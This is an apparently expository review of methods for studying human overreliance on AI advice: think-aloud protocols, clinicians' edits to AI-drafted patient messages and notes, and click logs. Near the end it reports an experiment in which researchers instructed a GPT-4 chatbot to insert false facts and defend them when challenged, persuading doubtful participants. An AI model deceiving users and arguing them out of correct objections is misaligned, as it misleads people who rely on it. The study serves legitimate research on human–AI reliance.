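Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, partly because people dislike them. People might also take longer to get used to rarer interruptions, though the experiment did not test this. To choose those cases, the system would need to predict when its advice was likely to be wrong, for example from a measure of its own uncertainty. People might then learn that an interruption means the advice is doubtful, and reject it for that reason. If the predictions were good, these rejections would usually be right, but a researcher could easily credit them to the person's own judgment instead of the accuracy of the warning.

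## Thinking aloud while judging an answer

A first answer typed before the AI's advice appears shows what a person concluded, but not how they got there. Researchers can study the reasoning by asking people to talk while they work. The resulting think-aloud protocol can include things a click log would miss, such as a passing doubt that the person never acted on. But people may leave out much of what influenced them, and they may sound thoughtful while being wrong.

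### From the instruction to the coded transcript

Researchers usually ask people to say whatever goes through their mind, let them practise, and remind them to keep talking when they fall silent. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), for example, ten students solved chemistry problems with tutoring software, and a researcher prompted any student who stayed silent for more than five seconds. Speech-recognition software then transcribed what they said, with a start and end time for each utterance.

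Researchers then write a coding scheme, which is a list of categories with rules for applying them, such as "gives a reason" or "doubts the first answer". Two or more coders apply it independently and compare results. They would sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each hear doubt in 70% of passages and agree on 80% of all passages. They would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Kappa is one when the coders agree on every passage and zero when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

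### Voicing thoughts and explaining them

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out the usual rules for thinking aloud in a 1980 paper and later in a book. They distinguish three levels of speech. At the first level, people say words that are already in their head, such as the digits in a sum. At the second, they put an image or another wordless thought into words. At the third, they explain themselves, which may require information they would not otherwise have thought about.

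Ericsson and Simon argued that the first two levels may slow people's thinking without changing its course, but that explaining can change it. An official who has to explain why a chatbot's case for a new bridge is convincing must look for reasons, and may come to prefer whichever option is easiest to defend.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had raised a more basic objection in 1977. In one of their experiments, people chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what causes their judgments, so they offer a plausible theory instead.

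Ericsson and Simon replied that such questions ask for an explanation, often after the event, while thinking aloud asks only for the thoughts a person is having. This is a good reason to treat the transcript as a record of what people attended to, but not of what influenced them. Someone thinking aloud while judging the stockings would probably not have mentioned the stockings' position either. Similarly, a chatbot's warm tone made people agree with more wrong answers in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, and someone swayed by the tone could easily talk only about the content.

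Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants to compare how well people did a task while speaking and in silence. For plain thinking aloud, the average effect was a correlation of −0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. Tasks tended to take longer with every kind of spoken report, so dwell times from a think-aloud session are a poor guide to how long people take when they work silently.

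Effects in opposite directions can also average to zero. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on a test of reasoning about abstract patterns. Other researchers have found that it can make people worse at recognising faces and solving puzzles that need a sudden insight. A study of a new task, such as judging a chatbot's argument, therefore needs a silent comparison group to show whether thinking aloud makes a difference.

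### Audible reflection on trick questions

In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) used thinking aloud to examine the cognitive reflection test, a set of questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. One question asks what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place. Many people immediately think first, but the right answer is second. Researchers normally assume that people who answer correctly have reflected and that people who give the tempting answer have not.

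The test's ten questions were all verbal because scores on the older mathematical version depend partly on skill at maths. In the first study, the researchers recruited 99 people on an American university campus and randomly assigned 47 to think aloud. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on the number of correct answers or tempting wrong answers. In the second study, 102 people thought aloud online.

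Coders noted whether the person reconsidered their first answer and whether they gave a reason for or against any answer. Either seems to have been enough for a response to count as reflective. In the campus study, average kappa was 0.59 for reconsidering and only 0.43 for giving reasons, so trained coders often disagreed about whether they had heard reflection. In the online study, the principal investigator coded all the recordings alone.

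| | Campus study | Online study |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with audible reflection | 80.2% | 68.5% |
| Correct answers without it | 19.8% | 31.5% |
| Tempting wrong answers with audible reflection | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| Tempting wrong answers without it | 71.5% | 75.8% |

Someone who answered correctly without reflecting aloud might say only "second". One person who reflected aloud but answered wrongly wondered whether the question was a trick, then still chose first place.

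Spoken reflection was a fairly strong sign of a correct answer here. If half of all answers were correct, these rates would make about 74% of the reflective answers correct in both studies, compared with 22% and 29% of the unreflective ones. A lack of reflection is a much weaker sign of a wrong answer when most answers are correct. If 90% of answers were correct and the rates stayed the same, a supervisor who rechecked the unreflective answers would find that 71% and 79% of them were correct.

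The coding may also make the link look stronger than it is. Coders rated each response before they learned the participant's final answer, but people often say their answer aloud. A coder who hears the right answer may be more likely to rate the words around it as reflective.

An even bigger problem for applying the result to AI is that the tempting answer to every question is wrong. Someone who distrusted every answer that came easily might therefore do well on the test but reject a lot of sound advice from a chatbot.

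It is also unclear how often reflection corrected a mistake. After each question, participants reported whether the tempting answer had occurred to them. Those who considered it more often also gave it more often, and Byrd and colleagues write that people who answered correctly were very unlikely to have considered it. But elsewhere in the paper they describe correct answers as coming after the tempting one. If the first description is right, much of the reflection behind correct answers consisted of reasons for a first answer that was already correct. That would fit Bago and De Neys' results on fast correct answers.

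Reflection seems to be a less reliable sign of accuracy on the mathematical version of the test. According to Byrd and colleagues, an earlier think-aloud study of that version found that 77% of correct responses began with the correct answer, and 39% of tempting wrong answers came with reflection on the first response. If the link between reflection and accuracy varies this much between two versions of one test, we can't assume it holds when people judge an AI's answer.

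In about 27% of the campus recordings, participants mentioned that they already knew at least one of the questions, in one case from TikTok. These participants gave more correct answers than the others, by more than one standard deviation. A log would have missed these remarks. With a transcript, researchers can sometimes distinguish prior knowledge from careful thought, provided the participant mentions already knowing the question.

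### Fact-checkers who left the page

In Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, the task was closer to checking an AI's answer, because participants had to find outside evidence.

The researchers watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites while thinking aloud. Participants could search the web as they normally would.

One task was to compare articles about bullying from two American organisations of paediatricians. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians is a group of a few hundred who broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Its site looks like that of a neutral medical body. Another task was to judge minimumwage.com, the site of a supposedly nonpartisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for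 restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute.

Wineburg and McGrew scored the conclusions, so they measured accuracy separately from what people said. Two coders scored about a quarter of the data, and their agreement (kappa = 0.90) was far higher than in Byrd and colleagues' study. Coders probably agree more easily on whether a conclusion is right than on whether someone reflected.

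| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time before leaving the College's first page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Never left that page | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 25 |
| Score for judging the College (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Score for judging the Academy (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Score for judging minimumwage.com (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |

Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, while 60% of the students chose the College. Only the Academy's site deserved trust, so someone suspicious of every site would have misjudged it. The result is therefore better evidence of discrimination than the reflection test, though it comes from a single pair of sites.

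The fact-checkers mainly used what Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading, leaving an unfamiliar site to see what others say about it. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name. He came back more than a minute later and recognised that the article's advice against singling out any group was aimed at programmes to protect gay pupils. Someone who timed only his first look would have thought him careless.

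The historians mostly stayed on the site and read the article. Seven of the ten commented on its references, and several said that citations to scientific journals made them trust it more. Byrd and colleagues' coders would probably have counted many of these comments as reflection, because they were spoken reasons for a judgment. But a misleading article can cite respectable journals, and the historians could not learn from the references who was behind the site.

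Leaving a page quickly was not enough either. Some students soon left the page about minimum wages but only clicked around the same site, and one spent two minutes on its interactive map. A historian tried to look elsewhere, but she typed the site's name as separate words and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to reading the site.

Digital Promise, an education organisation, says the fact-checkers took longer than the others to sort through search results and to reach conclusions. The second claim doesn't fit the minimum-wage task, in which all ten fact-checkers identified the public relations firm, taking about three and a half minutes on average. Only six historians identified it, in an average of six minutes, as did 40% of the students, in about seven.

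Fact-checkers do this for a living, so they may also have known more about lobbying groups and which sources to trust. There is some evidence that other people can learn the technique. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added lessons on it to an online college nutrition course, and students read laterally more often and scored significantly better afterwards. Practice at the test may explain some of that improvement.

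### Thinking aloud while using a chatbot

Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, combined a think-aloud protocol with a measure of accuracy. They gave 22 people a web search engine and a chatbot side by side. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and did not cite sources. Before and after using the tools, participants said whether each of four medical treatments works and how confident they were. The researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which summarise the clinical evidence.

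| Does it work? | Correct answer | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before (1–7) | Confidence after (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antioxidants for female subfertility | No | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Sealants against tooth decay | Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Melatonin for jet lag | Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Traction for low back pain | No | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed after people searched, going from 64% to 61%, but they became much more likely to say that a treatment works. They said this of about 66% of the effective treatments before searching and 98% afterwards. For the ineffective treatments, the figure rose from 39% to 75%. Their confidence rose most on the two questions where they did worse.

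People also consulted both the search engine and the chatbot more often on those two questions, in 59% and 73% of sessions, compared with 36% for each of the other questions. They may have checked more because they found the questions hard, but most still did not reach the right answer. Everyone thought aloud, so the study can't show whether talking helped or hindered them.

Mayerhofer and colleagues used the transcripts and screen recordings to identify 78 tactics. Two coders refined the scheme until their agreement, on a measure similar to kappa, reached 0.63, and one researcher then coded all the transcripts. The tactics help us understand what people try, but the researchers needed the yes-or-no answers to find out that participants were so often wrong.

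In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) used thinking aloud only to prepare an experiment on fact-checking with AI. Five people judged claims using an AI verdict, an explanation and two evidence documents. After three sessions, the researchers noticed that people often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. So instead of asking whether the claim was true, they asked people to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. They also added a limit of five minutes per claim.

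Warren and colleagues measured accuracy and reliance in the main experiment, with 208 people who were not in the pilot. The five people in the pilot may have read as thoroughly as they did because a researcher was listening. In Kim and colleagues' work, people on a video call checked sources much more often than people online did.

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use a chatbot of their choice for 30 minutes on tasks from their own work, and then interviewed them. They did not score accuracy. The observer also asked participants for their reasons during the task, and Ericsson and Simon warned that this kind of explaining could change people's thinking. Participants did not know at first that the study was about verification, so they had less reason to check answers just because they were being watched.

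The transcripts show why some errors went uncorrected. Six participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without checking further. One saw that a summary gave the wrong version of an AI model but decided the mistake did not matter for her purpose. An experimenter who had planted that error and checked only for a correction would have counted it as missed. Thinking aloud can separate noticing a mistake from acting on it, much as the recall questions in the life-support simulation separated opening a gauge from taking in its reading.

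Checking one claim could also make people less careful about the next. One participant checked a quotation from ChatGPT against the original paper, found it there, and did not check the next two. Another opened a paper but discarded it because they believed the search tool's mistaken label for it. People who knew a topic well often checked because something clashed with what they knew, while people new to it often did not check at all. Several participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing.

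Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see most quick decisions not to verify. People mentioned a decision only if they were conscious of making it. This is a serious gap in a study of reliance, because an answer that someone accepts without thinking about it may leave nothing in the transcript. A coder can count spoken doubts, but silence may mean that the person knew the answer was right or that they never thought to question it.

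Asking people about their habits afterwards doesn't fill this gap. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people deal with chatbots' false statements, 38% of participants said they always verify the output, 51% selectively and 11% never. These are self-reports, and they don't measure how people behave or how accurately they judge. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, browsing records showed that far more than 11% of participants never visited an ordinary website. The samples and tasks differ, but people who rarely check may well recall checking when it mattered. One participant in the qualitative study reported verifying answers only when they seemed wrong or unclear, which would leave a fluent and plausible mistake unchecked.

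## Edits to drafts written by AI

People who doubt what an AI wrote may change it without ever voicing the doubt. Software can compare an AI's draft with the version a person approved and list every word they added, removed or replaced. Hospitals have many such pairs, because doctors now use AI to draft replies to patients and notes on consultations.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors' edits remove errors, in a simulation they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

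- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One gave generic advice about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that only five to seven of the 20 doctors corrected any given error in the AI-written drafts. One doctor corrected all four errors. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent the faulty drafts without changing anything.

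These figures imply that between four and eight doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in it. Roughly half of the edited faulty drafts therefore still contained the error when doctors sent them. Editing a draft, like opening the right gauges in the life-support simulation, did not guarantee finding the error.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 90% of the doctors said after the task that they trusted the AI's performance, and 95% found the drafts helpful. Fewer agreed that the drafts were safe to use (75%) or accurate (70%). At least 17 of the 20 doctors must have both trusted the AI and sent a faulty reply. Their trust had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. But because nearly all the doctors reported trusting the AI, their answers could hardly distinguish the better reviewers from the worse ones.

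Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts contained no error. Testing that would require varying the share of faulty drafts. Neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project gives figures for how the doctors treated the sound drafts, so the reported results show overreliance but not how well the doctors told faulty drafts from sound ones.

### Measuring the size of an edit

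Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another, usually counted in characters. *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction* used it as one measure of the accuracy of AI-generated clinical notes. Edit distance does not measure how much an edit changes the meaning. Changing "hypotension" (low blood pressure) to "hypertension" (high blood pressure) takes two steps, while deleting "Kind regards" takes 12.

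The share of words changed is the number of words the editor removed or replaced, divided by the number of words in the draft. Suppose a 200-word draft contains one false sentence of 12 words. One editor rewrites 30 words to adjust the greeting and tone, which changes 15% of the draft but leaves the error. Another deletes the false sentence, which changes only 6% of the draft. Ranking the editors by share of words changed would put the first above the second, even though only the second removed the error.

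A third editor might delete the whole draft and start again. This changes 100% of the text and certainly removes the error, but it also removes 188 words that may have been fine.

A useful measure therefore has to record where an edit is made. Experimenters who planted a false sentence can check whether it is still there after editing. This is harder when the error is an omission, as in the blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts, because there may be no false sentence to find and the missing warning could be added almost anywhere. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, says that omissions may also be particularly hard for reviewers to notice. But the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study missed all four errors about equally often, including the misspelled medicine.

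The measure also has to record whether the edit changes the meaning, and how. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) studied nine eye doctors in India who answered patients' questions about cataract surgery. One AI draft contained the false statement that no needle goes into the eye during the operation. One doctor corrected it to say that surgeons use needles for some steps, and another told the AI to remove the sentence. Both edits removed the error, but only the correction answered the patient's question.

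Finally, researchers need to know how often an editor worsens sound passages. Suppose two editors review drafts containing ten false sentences and 150 sound ones.

| | Light editor | Heavy editor |
|---|---|---|
| False sentences corrected | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Sound sentences made worse | 15 of 150 | 45 of 150 |
| H, sound sentences kept sound | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| F, false sentences left in | 0.40 | 0.20 |
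| d′, discrimination | 1.53 | 1.37 |

The heavy editor corrects two more errors than the light editor but also spoils 30 more sentences that were sound. If a study counted only corrections, the heavy editor would rank first, even though the light editor is slightly better at telling sound sentences from false ones. Rewording a sound sentence without changing its meaning should count as accepting it. Otherwise, an editor with strong views on style will appear to distrust the AI.

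Many studies don't separate how much of a draft was edited from what was changed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that researchers commonly use edit distance and message length. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that the usual text-similarity scores give a single result for a whole note and don't show what content changed.

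### Drafts that nobody changed

A doctor who sends a draft unchanged may have read it carefully and found it correct, skimmed it, or noticed a fault and decided it was too small to fix. An answer that someone copies and pastes from a chatbot is ambiguous in the same way.

In Sharma and colleagues' study, doctors edited only 34 of the 144 AI drafts they could change directly. This was mostly reasonable. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rarely rated these answers harmful. They did so seven times, compared with 14 times for answers that doctors had written from scratch.

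The times suggest that many of the doctors read the drafts they didn't edit. They spent an average of 27.9 seconds on each answer in this condition and 50.2 seconds on the ones they edited, so they spent about 21 seconds on an average unedited draft. The drafts had around 60 words, which most adults can read in about 15 seconds. Because these times are averages, doctors may still have approved some drafts at a glance.

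People may also leave a draft unedited when they disagree with it. One doctor, who normally advises patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, didn't change a draft that gave one week. He explained that it was "not completely wrong", and that he had edited only where he strongly disagreed. His judgment was independent, but it doesn't show up in the edit log because he didn't act on it. It is also unclear whether leaving the advice unchanged was a mistake, since surgeons differ on such timings.

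The ease of editing also affects how much doctors change. When they had to tell the AI what to change instead of typing in the draft, they edited 51 of 144 answers to the same questions, 50% more than when they typed. Three doctors did one session on their phones and found it awkward to move the cursor or delete long passages. A doctor using a phone may therefore leave a sentence that they would have changed at a desk.

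If researchers know which drafts are faulty, they can work out how strongly a lack of edits indicates that a draft is sound. Suppose doctors send 40% of faulty drafts unchanged, about the rate in Biro and colleagues' simulation, and 80% of sound ones. With 14 sound drafts and four faulty ones, about one in eight unchanged drafts would be faulty, compared with two in nine of all drafts. But if doctors also sent only 40% of sound drafts unchanged, two in nine unchanged drafts would be faulty, the same as overall, and a supervisor could not use the lack of edits to judge whether a draft was sound.

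### What clinicians change in practice

Much of the field data comes from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared 62,811 sections of these notes before and after editing. On average, clinicians deleted 3.4 sentences from each section, replaced 0.8 and added 2.6. These counts show that clinicians revise the drafts rather than just sign them, but not how many of the deleted sentences were false.

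*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* found that clinicians added a median of 50 words to each of 248 AI-written notes and deleted a median of zero. In at least half of the notes, they kept every word the AI wrote. False statements are hard to correct without deleting words, except by inserting a word such as "not". The word counts therefore don't show whether those notes contained few false statements or the clinicians left false statements in.

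How much a clinician edits also seems to be partly a personal habit, like opening sources. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) classed 84.5% of clinicians as moderate editors and 13.5% as heavy editors. The heavy editors cut about seven times as many clinical terms on average, and the paper suggests that they were restructuring whole drafts. They may have caught more errors this way, or they may have just preferred their own layout. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that billing rules and legal worries also prompt edits.

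Even an edit to the medical content doesn't always correct a mistake. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,000 notes from a commercial AI scribe and estimates that more than 45% contained at least one edit that the AI's inputs did not support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that nobody mentioned during the consultation. That improves the note, but it doesn't show whether the doctor would have noticed a false statement in the draft. The estimate is rough because it relies on an AI tagger, which flagged 57% of the notes, and on one researcher's check of a sample of only 20, which confirmed 80%.

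*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) came closer to linking clinicians' choices to errors. The study used 1,570 patient messages from Stanford's health system, where clinicians had used the AI's draft for 132 and discarded it for the rest. An AI checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. Some of this gap may come from clinicians noticing errors. But simple questions probably produce drafts that have fewer errors and that clinicians are happier to use, so the gap could appear even if nobody was checking carefully.

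The checker was also unreliable, assigning exactly the same error codes as a doctor on only half of 100 messages. Chen and colleagues report that subtle clinical errors, such as failing to escalate a patient's care, were relatively more common in the drafts clinicians used. That's plausible, since a wrong name in the greeting is much easier to spot. However, the checker found only 36 errors in the used drafts, and the largest of these increases was 1.1 percentage points, or at most one or two errors.

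None of these field studies tests whether clinicians who change more of a draft also remove more of its errors. Chen and colleagues checked the drafts but not the replies that clinicians sent, so the error rates they report don't show whether editing reduced errors.

Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, using AI reviewers and checks by two clinicians. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes were faulty, depending on the standard. Changing an AI reviewer's instructions, but not its model or evidence, raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A clinician who corrected three errors in a note might have caught every error by one standard and very few by another. Seeded errors avoid this problem, though they may not resemble the mistakes a scribe usually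 makes.

### Edits that help and edits that harm

Reviewing a draft can remove many errors. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make a sentence read oddly, so they may be easier to catch than a fluent but false sentence.

Results were less encouraging when doctors edited an AI's diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google system that interviewed actors playing patients, then wrote a note and a draft message to the patient. Experienced doctors reviewed and edited its work in 60 simulated cases. Independent doctors judged that the edits had improved the diagnoses in only four cases and made them worse in 13. They also thought 43.3% of the messages to patients had not been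 edited appropriately.

The reviewing doctors did better when editing drafts by people. They improved the diagnoses in 12 of the 60 cases when less experienced doctors had written the notes, and in 10 when nurse practitioners or physician assistants had. The independent doctors had rated the AI's diagnoses more highly before editing, which left more room for edits to make them worse. Equally skilled editors can therefore look useful or harmful depending on how good the drafts are.

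Vedadi and colleagues note that the editors and the independent doctors may have had different clinical settings in mind, so some of the apparent harm could be ordinary disagreement between professionals. They also report that the editors consistently corrected details the AI had made up. The editors had the full interview transcript beside the note, so they could check each detail against what the patient had said. A diagnosis requires more judgment, and the transcript alone may not settle it.

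### Time saved

Hospitals often introduce AI drafts to save time, and many studies measure edits to see whether they do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers in New York, who used the AI's draft in 19.4% of cases. They took a median of 331 seconds to reply with a draft and 355 without one, according to NYU Stern, though time spent reviewing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the saving. The workers chose when to use a draft, so the replies written with one may have been faster because they were easier.

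Time saved can increase when people check drafts less, and someone who approved every draft unread would save the most. In Sharma and colleagues' study, doctors took 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 50.2 seconds when they edited the AI's draft, a difference too small to matter. Nearly all of the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged.

Some researchers estimate the work of editing without watching anyone edit. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) compares an AI draft with a reply that a clinician wrote independently. It counts the content they share (M), the content the clinician would have to delete from the draft (D) and the content they would have to add (A), and combines them into a standard score called F1:

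F1 = 2M / (2M + D + A)

If the draft shares four points with the clinician's reply, has two extra points and is missing two, the score is 8/12, or about 0.67. A higher score means less editing. Patient Care Online (2026) cautions that such results show agreement with doctors' replies and are not evidence that the drafts are safer. The score treats the clinician's reply as correct, so a draft that repeats a clinician's mistake will score higher than one that gets the point right.

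## Mouse and keyboard logs of work with a chatbot that gives false information

Comparing an AI's draft with the final text shows only what a person changed. A mouse and keyboard log shows some of what they did beforehand, including when they scrolled, paused, copied a passage or went back to the chatbot with a question. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues looked for sequences of these actions that distinguish people who rely too much on a chatbot's false statements from people who don't.

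### Three tasks with planted errors

The 77 participants, from two universities, worked in a web browser for about an hour and a half. The task filled the left half of the screen, and the right half held a search engine and a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers told participants to use the chatbot and take the work seriously, and warned that they might be paid less otherwise.

In one task, participants ranked 15 items by their importance to someone stranded on the moon or in the desert. They did one scenario with the chatbot and the other without it. Experts supplied the correct rankings. For the moon, the chatbot ranked a box of matches third, although the experts had ranked it last because nothing burns there. It ranked the oxygen tanks eighth instead of first.

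In another task, participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and the researchers gave the chatbot 11 altered facts to include in its summary. Participants could check these against the article but could not search the web. In the last task, participants planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers gave the chatbot 20 false statements to use, such as wrong admission prices, but this time participants could search the web. In every task, the researchers told the chatbot to defend its errors if anyone questioned them.

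For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score is the share of the planted statements that ended up in the participant's text. Someone whose summary repeats four of the 11 scores 0.36. The ranking task needs two steps. S is the average distance between a participant's position for an item and the experts' position, and D is how much worse the participant did with the chatbot:

D = S with the chatbot − S without it

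overreliance = (D − smallest D) / (largest D − smallest D)

The smallest and largest D are those of any participant, so the scores run from zero to one.

None of these scores measures how well participants told the chatbot's true statements from its false ones. The scores for the summary and the trip give no credit for keeping true statements, so a participant who distrusted everything the chatbot wrote would score very well. A participant who listed only three attractions would also score very well, because a short itinerary has little room for false statements.

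The ranking score does penalise people for rejecting good advice, since the chatbot put some items in roughly the right place. But it measures how much the chatbot harmed a person's ranking, which depends heavily on how well that person does alone. Suppose two participants copy the chatbot's moon ranking exactly, which gives an S of 6.25 on the 12 items that counted. If one had an S of 2 alone and the other had 4, their D values are 4.25 and 2.25. With a smallest D of zero and a largest of 4.25, the first participant scores 1 and the second only 0.53, although both deferred completely.

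### From events to clusters

After removing incomplete logs, the researchers had 62 recordings of the ranking task, 70 of the summary and 60 of the trip. They searched these for recurring behaviour in five steps:

1. They merged small movements into larger events, such as one continuous scroll, and described each event with 37 numbers. These cover the type of event, the time, the page and details such as the length of any pasted text.
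2. They cut each recording into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second. Every window received the participant's overreliance score for the whole task.
3. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. This reduced each window to 64 numbers, which should be similar for windows with similar sequences of actions.
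4. They used a clustering algorithm to group windows whose 64 numbers were close together, and kept the clusters that appeared under at least three different settings.
5. They compared each cluster's training windows with the test windows assigned to it. A cluster passed if the average overreliance scores of the two sets differed by less than 0.15 and a statistical test found no significant difference between them.

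Of 154 clusters, 54 passed. In 18 of those, overreliance was significantly higher or lower than in the rest of the data. Most recurring sequences of clicks and scrolls were therefore not dependable signs of higher or lower overreliance.

Liu and colleagues then examined the 20 most typical windows in each cluster to work out what people were doing. They had considered asking participants to think aloud, but in pilot sessions people stopped talking when unsupervised and found the work more demanding when supervised. Instead, after each task, participants explained in two sentences how they had reached their answer.

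### What people with high and low scores did

| Task | Clusters with high overreliance | Clusters with low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes followed by edits |
| Summary and trip | – | Reading the task page at the start |
| Ranking | Going back to the chatbot before each choice | Reading the chatbot's answer, then ranking alone |
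| Summary | Fast scrolling, then one long copy or paste | Small edits at precise places |
| Ranking | A long pause, then a follow-up question to the chatbot | – |

Copying is linked to overreliance partly because someone who pastes a whole paragraph copies its false statements along with its true ones, and the overreliance score counts the false ones. If the chatbot had been accurate, the same copying would have been a quick way to produce a good itinerary. Frequent pasting exposes a person to the chatbot's mistakes, but it doesn't show that they are bad at recognising them.

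Early reading is the most encouraging of the five patterns. About 16 or 17 seconds into the summary and trip tasks, some participants only scrolled through the task page, pausing occasionally. This pattern never appeared in a cluster with high overreliance. One participant with a low overreliance score recalled having "a rough outline in my mind" before using the chatbot, which is the kind of preparation that designers of answer-first interfaces hope to encourage.

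Reading first would help in the summary task because someone who knows the article can notice that the chatbot has changed it. But in the trip task, the correct admission prices were on other websites, so reading the instructions could not have exposed a wrong one. Early reading there may instead reflect motivation, or people may have planned their trip first and needed less from the chatbot. Low scorers were also not the only ones who read early, since the shorter windows of the summary task showed early reading in clusters with ordinary scores too. A high scorer may well have read the task first without their windows ending up in a high-scoring cluster.

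### Doubts that ended in agreement

In the last pattern in the table, nine participants in the ranking task did nothing on the task page for a while, then typed and deleted text in the chatbot's window. The researchers interpret this as hesitation followed by a challenge, and the participants' messages support that interpretation. One participant asked, "But there is no air on the moon?", which is the right objection to ranking matches third. Unexpectedly, the pattern appeared only in clusters with high overreliance. One participant with a high score wrote, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me."

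These people paused, noticed a problem and raised it, but then gave in. Someone looking for signs of independent judgment would probably have picked them as the good judges.

Liu and colleagues suggest that these participants sensed an error but failed to look for outside evidence. That seems a little unfair, because the ranking task was meant to rely on common sense and participants did it without outside information. Besides using their own knowledge, they could only question the chatbot, which was instructed to defend its mistakes. Asking a follow-up question is a poor way to check an answer, because the reply comes from the source the person already doubts. Ordinary chatbots sometimes admit a mistake when challenged, but they also sometimes abandon a correct answer, so asking again is unreliable outside the laboratory too.

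The scoring may also have made these doubters look worse than others who deferred just as much. A person who knows that the moon has no air has good reason to question the matches and probably ranks the items well when working alone, so their D will be large if the chatbot then persuades them. Someone who knew less and copied the list without questioning it could have a lower overreliance score.

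Nine people is also a small group, and the pattern appeared at only one window length, 50 seconds. Both pages were on the screen at once, so a person whose mouse rested on the task page may have been reading the chatbot's answer during the pause. The evidence shows that people can question a chatbot and then accept its error, but not how often this happens.

### One score and hundreds of windows

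The clusters contain far more windows than people. A 15-minute recording contains up to 841 windows of 60 seconds, and each shares 59 seconds with the next. All windows from one recording have the same overreliance score. Sixty participants could therefore produce about 50,000 windows but only 60 independent scores.

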